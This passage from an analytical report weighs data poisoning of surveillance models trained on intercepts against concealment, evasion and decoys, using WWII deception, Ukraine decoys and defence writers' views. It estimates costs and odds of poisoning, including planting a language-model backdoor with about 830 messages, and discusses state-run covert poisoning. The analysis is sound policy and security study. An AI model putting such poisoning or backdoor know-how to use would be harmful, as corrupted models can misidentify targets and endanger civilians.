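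Questions from the enemy were another source of feedback. The Abwehr praised Frutos and sent him more detailed questionnaires, from which the Americans also learned what the Germans didn't know. An agency that trains a model on intercepts doesn't send its surveillance targets questions. To get feedback as good as Masterman's, a poisoner would have to intercept the messages in which the agency's engineers discuss their new model's mistakes.

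A simple calculation shows what that feedback is worth. Suppose a courier will carry his phone only if he thinks the poison has worked. If he is right, he gains a benefit $b$, such as being able to warn the port of a delay. If he is wrong, he suffers a loss $c$, which is probably his arrest. With a probability $p$ that the poison worked, carrying the phone makes sense only if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

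At the couriers' invented 3.4% chance that the poison worked, the warning would have to be worth about 28 times as much to him as staying free. If he then gets a sign that is eight times as likely to appear if the poison worked as if it failed, the required ratio falls to about 3.6. A second, independent and equally strong sign brings it below one half, so he can reasonably take the phone even if staying free is worth twice as much to him as the warning. MI5 collected such signs for years, but the couriers might wait just as long and see nothing they could interpret.

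### Rubber tanks and wooden rockets

Other deceptions needed no double agents. The US Army's 23rd Headquarters Special Troops, later nicknamed the Ghost Army, had about 1,100 men who used inflatable tanks, recorded engine noise and false radio traffic to imitate much larger units. They carried out more than 20 operations in Europe in 1944 and 1945. In March 1945 they imitated two divisions preparing to cross the Rhine at a place where the Americans did not plan to cross. Two divisions had some 30,000 men, or about 27 for each man in the unit. The illusion had to last only until the real crossing began elsewhere.

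Decoys have been cheap in Ukraine too. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of an American rocket launcher had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, said in 2023 that it could make a dummy howitzer for less than $1,000. Crews learn that a decoy has worked when a missile hits it.

Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that successful decoys produce false alarms, which the side they fool can immediately use as training examples. The next decoy may therefore have to be better.

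Traditional deception can also fool machines. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US Air Force placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to search the data for North Vietnamese supply traffic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project expensive, mildly successful at best and easy for the enemy to spoof. The North Vietnamese only had to give the sensors something false to detect, without corrupting what the computers had learned.

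The success rate of deception is harder to establish. In his 1969 study *Stratagem*, the American political scientist Barton Whaley compared battles fought since 1914 and found that commanders who used deception usually achieved surprise. He later analysed 93 cases of strategic deception with Ronald Sherwin. His data also suggested that a ruse works best when it confirms what the enemy already believes, as GARBO's did for generals who expected an attack at Calais.

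The success rate Whaley found is probably too high, because historians are more likely to write about a ruse that worked than one that failed unnoticed. Still, he had dozens of documented successes to study, whereas nobody has documented a surveillance target poisoning a model trained on intercepts.

### The ledger

The table puts the four responses side by side. The entries for poisoning assume a model that learns from intercepts.

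| | Concealment | Evasion | Traditional deception | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence needed beforehand** | Which channels may be unsafe | What the current model flags | A channel the enemy trusts, and what he expects | Channel, selection, labels, and whether the agency retrains |
| **Money and people** | Couriers, vehicles and time | Little, for crude changes | From under $1,000 for a dummy gun to 1,100 soldiers | Little for text; many helpers for travel and calling habits |
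| **True information given up** | Very little | Whatever the disguised calls still contain | A great deal if agents are involved; little for decoys | The helpers' contacts and movements |
| **Disruption to own communications** | Severe | Moderate | Slight | Slight for members, heavy for helpers |
| **Delay before any effect** | None | None | Hours for a decoy, months for a new agent | Until a retrained model enters service |
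| **Feedback** | Fewer raids, which may have other causes | The same | Missile strikes, troop movements, questionnaires, decrypted messages | Almost none |
| **How long the benefit lasts** | As long as discipline holds | Until the model changes | Days for a decoy, years for a good agent | While the false data or its effect on the model remains |
| **Loss if discovered** | The silence attracts attention | The disguise becomes a warning sign | The enemy works out the truth from the lie | The same, and the helpers become suspects |

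The GARBO case illustrates the last row. If the Germans had realised that Britain controlled him, his insistence on Calais would have pointed them to Normandy. False training data can reveal its purpose in the same way. If engineers found that a hundred villagers had staged night journeys between the hill town and the port, they would know which road the group wanted the model to ignore.

Evasion involves short delays for both the evader and the defender. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and sending out a software update takes hours. Noticing the evasion is the slow step, and it depends on luck and how often somebody checks the model's work. A courier's disguise might therefore last a year or fail within a week of an analyst's first suspicion.

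### If a surveillance target can poison, it can hide

The main argument against poisoning follows from the first row of the ledger. The couriers must know that the agency collects from the phone network before they stage any calls. With that knowledge, they can stay off the phone tonight without knowing anything about labels or retraining. If they also know which phone the agency listens to, they can send the patrols to the wrong road by tomorrow. Poisoning would take more effort, and they would have to wait for the next model.

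Zhang and colleagues similarly found that evasion attacks calculated against a model demand a lot of knowledge, and that older ways of hiding are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate at hiding a moving vehicle would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to follow the vehicle. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an intruder who already has access to a system will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical than a mathematical attack on its model.

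The historical cases support the argument too, since the KGB kept quiet about the Berlin Tunnel and Hamas relied mainly on going dark.

The argument is strongest for concealment, because poisoning through a channel requires everything that hiding from it requires. It is weaker for evasion and traditional deception. An evader has to know what the current model flags, while a poisoner can manage with facts that stay true after the model is replaced, such as where its labels come from. A deceiver has to know what a particular analyst or general believes, which may be harder to learn than how an agency samples phone records. Even a surveillance target that is able to hide may have to give up too much to do so.

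#### Organisations that cannot go silent

Eight couriers can carry memory cards, but an army with thousands of vehicles can't operate that way, and most large merchant ships have to broadcast their positions. For organisations like these, the disruption listed under concealment in the ledger may be worse than the surveillance.

An army's commanders also don't have to decide whether to trust the poison without feedback, because they will move their trucks whether or not a foreign model notices them. If the poisoning fails unnoticed, they have wasted the effort but taken no extra risk on the road. Poisoning without feedback is therefore much more reasonable for an army than for a courier who would otherwise have left his phone at home.

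An organisation that can't hide everything can often hide what matters most. Hamas restricted its plan to a small cell while the rest of its members kept talking. The objection is more convincing for visible activity, such as the movement of ships and truck convoys, than for plans that a few people can make in a room.

#### Cheap text

Poisoning takes much less labour now that language models can generate text. Two callers need about 111 hours to speak a million words. A language model can write that much in an afternoon for perhaps $20, and speech software can read it aloud in many voices. Software can also keep thousands of invented conversations consistent with one another, which would have been one of the KGB's main difficulties if it had tried to fake the traffic in Berlin.

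The remaining work is physical. Every call needs a phone, an account and a plausible circle of contacts. If the model learns from metadata, somebody has to carry the phone along the road at night, which a text generator can't do. Generating text also doesn't help the couriers learn whether the agency keeps their calls or how it labels them.

Traditional deception is getting easier in the same way. GARBO and his case officer wrote the reports of 28 imaginary sub-agents by hand, while a modern case officer could use software to run hundreds. So poisoning doesn't become the better choice just because it gets easier.

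#### One model, many mistakes

A successful lie usually leads to one bad decision, whereas a corrupted model can repeat a mistake every day until somebody replaces it. This could make up for a low chance of success. Suppose a staged story has a 50% chance of saving one courier from arrest, and poisoning has the couriers' 3.4% chance of working at all. Leaving other costs aside, poisoning is the better bet if a corrupted model would prevent more than

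$$\frac{0.5}{0.034} \approx 15$$

arrests. Eight couriers who already avoid phones don't have 15 arrests to prevent. A state that wants to keep 2,000 trucks out of a rival's reports might easily have that many chances to gain.

A poisoned model's mistakes matter only if no other source corrects them. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining photographs, radar and intercepted signals, because an attack designed for one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the others. Similarly, an informer or a checkpoint might still report a courier whom a poisoned model misses.

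Combining sources can also go wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had three kinds of sensor, but its software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. An agency that combines its sources badly could lose track of a courier in the same way. Mistakes last longest where there is little to check a model against. Hershkovitz gives the example of satellite surveillance, where there may be nobody on the ground to correct a misclassification for months.

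### An armed group of 200

Suppose the eight couriers belong to a group of 200 people, and the agency picks 100,000 phones at random from 55 million to serve as its model's innocent examples, as the NSA did for SKYNET. To poison the model, each member persuades one relative to imitate a courier's phone habits for half an hour a day. The figures below cover 90 days and are invented, except for the sampling rate.

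| | Work involved | Hours | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concealment** | 8 couriers make two six-hour trips a week each | 1,248 | The first trip |
| **Evasion** | The same couriers add an hour per trip to travel with commuters | 208 extra | The first trip |
| **Traditional deception** | Three staged stories, at four hours each | 12 | The same night |
| **Poisoning** | 200 relatives imitate couriers | 9,000 | After the next retraining |

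The relatives would put in about seven times as many hours as the couriers. The expected number of their phones in the sample would be only 0.36, so the group would have about a 30% chance of getting even one in, and no way to find out whether it had succeeded.

The relatives would also be in danger from the first day, because they would be trying to look like couriers and the model already in use was built to find people who look like couriers. Some might be arrested before the agency retrained anything. If the agency then labelled their phones "courier", the next model would be better at catching the group's real couriers.

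Poisoning could take less work if the agency trains a language model. At two minutes each, the 830 or so messages needed to plant a simple backdoor would take less than 28 hours. But a strange phrase that appears in 830 messages among the relatives of 200 people would make those relatives easy for an analyst to find. The group also couldn't test the backdoor and might have no use for it.

On these figures, the group should keep its secrets off the phone and occasionally stage a false story when it can watch which road the patrols take. Its couriers can travel with commuters at little extra cost. Poisoning makes sense only if someone else pays for it, such as a friendly government that runs a phone company and can invent the records.

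### A state with its own intelligence service

A state could supply the labour. If it assigned 1,100 people (as many as the Ghost Army had) to stage 20 calls a day each, they would make about eight million calls a year, 18 times the number of conversations that the CIA and MI6 processed from the Berlin Tunnel. But in a region where five million phones make five calls a day each, the staged calls would still be less than 0.1% of the traffic, and 1,100 people would know about the operation.

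Poisoning takes fewer extra resources when a state can use people and machines that it has to employ anyway. A navy that repeats its exercises until a rival's model classifies them as routine is also training its crews, so the poisoning requires little beyond some inconvenient scheduling. Since human analysts get used to the exercises too, traditional deception and poisoning are the same activity here, and the navy doesn't need to know whether a person or a model is analyzing the exercises.

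A state can buy intelligence that an armed group can't. With someone inside the agency who could read the training files, the chance of success in the invented example rose to about 43%. Relying on the poison is then worthwhile if the benefit of success is more than about 1.3 times the loss from failure. But the insider's reports on agents, codes and war plans could be worth far more than a distorted model, and every staged call that depends on his information raises the risk of exposing him.

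States also have more to lose from discovery. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, Major Aaron Conti, an American army lawyer, discusses two of the dangers. The other side may retaliate in kind, which worries him because American forces rely heavily on open, commercial and foreign data. A corrupted model may also cause civilian deaths, and the other side may blame the poisoner. For a surveillance target, those civilians might be its own people, because a state that teaches a targeting model to overlook its soldiers can't be certain whom the model will pick out instead.

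The damage to trust can also spread. According to Andrew, Anthony Blunt and the other Cambridge spies supplied such good information that Moscow decided in 1943 they must be part of a British deception, and doubted them until a few months before D-Day. Britain benefited from a deception it never carried out. Hershkovitz expects the same with AI, because suspicion of poisoning alone can lead commanders to slow down, overrule their systems or abandon them. A state seeking this effect might spend less by spreading a rumour than by staging a million calls.

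### Public text and secret intercepts

Writers on defence disagree about whether poisoning is a serious threat, but many of them are thinking of different data. In an April 2026 memorandum published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz calls the barriers to entry "remarkably low" because a few hundred samples can change a model. His four cases are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016; the research on poisoning Wikipedia and large image collections; the pro-Kremlin Pravda network; and a study in which researchers tampered with data used to predict warfarin doses.

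None of these cases involved secret intercepts. Anyone could talk to Tay and see its answers, Wikipedia and the Pravda network are on the open web, and the warfarin researchers already had the data. The cases are good evidence that poisoning is easy when a poisoner can reach the data.

Mark Ginsberg makes a similar case in Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026). He cites an Atlantic Council audit that found Pravda material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI companies use for training. One major downloadable model repeated such material almost word for word when prompted. The audit is better evidence than most because it traces the text from collection to a trained model. The auditors could trace it only because both the archive and the model were open to inspection. Ginsberg says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered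 the problem in its own systems.

The couriers' five probabilities give a rough measure of how much the type of data matters. Suppose that a propagandist's pages are certain to be collected, kept and used in training, and that the model needs no labels. Four of the five probabilities are then 1, leaving only the invented 0.4 for effect. His chance of success is 40%, compared with 3.4% for the couriers. Both are assumed to be equally skilled at writing poison, so the entire twelvefold difference comes from access to the data. Real web pages have to get through companies' filters, so the true difference is probably smaller.

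Hershkovitz connects the two kinds of data by arguing that agencies build classified models on top of public ones. Propaganda about a war or a border dispute can reach a classified model this way, and an analyst's assistant might repeat it. This route is of little use to the couriers, since nothing on the web identifies their phones. The balance may also change. Ginsberg mentions that the Pentagon announced in March 2026 that it was exploring training models on classified data. He welcomes this as a partial step towards safer models, but it would also give surveillance targets a reason to care about what gets into that data.

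Zhang and colleagues, who are the most sceptical, tested only evasion. They left decoys for later work and assumed that the enemy couldn't get inside American networks. Their finding that an attacker needs to know a lot therefore doesn't contradict Hershkovitz on poisoned web pages. It applies more closely to intercepts, where an outsider also has to guess at a system he can't see.

Conti proposes that the United States poison its rivals' military models through covert action, and calls this relatively cheap. But he expects recruiting one of the rival's own AI engineers to work best, and he describes that method as the hardest and riskiest. False data is therefore easier to make than to put in the right place. He also accepts that poisoning would raise the odds of a misidentification rather than guarantee one, and suggests pairing it with camouflage and decoys.

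In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that poisoning the data China uses to develop AI would probably not count as a use of force and could be lawful if carefully designed, though they don't advocate it. One of their precedents is the Soviet pipeline explosion, which may not have happened as they describe it.

Bresnick and Probasco, writing in November 2026, note that armies now depend heavily on large collections of data. The US military has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases. Much of the data behind such systems comes from commercial or open sources that an opponent can observe and often contribute to. Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting this data could also harm civilians who rely on it. Traditional deception, such as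 a courier's misleading phone call, is unlikely to cause that harm.

Chinese military writers treat poisoning as one of several ways to attack an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine of attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. The attacks on data include inserting corrupted examples and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to radar and heat sensors. In this report's terms, most of these attacks are evasion or traditional deception. Some of the Chinese companies the article names sell camouflage, inflatable radar vehicles or signal jammers, and others sell software for testing AI models and protecting them from attack. The article mentions none that sells poisoned training data.

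Articles in military newspapers show what officers are discussing, but they are weak evidence of what their forces can do. Defense One describes a more concrete case, an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert. The winning commander used decoy guns and imitation signals. The other side's AI-assisted targeting led it to fire on what it took for enemy artillery, which gave away its own positions, and it lost more than half of its firing units.
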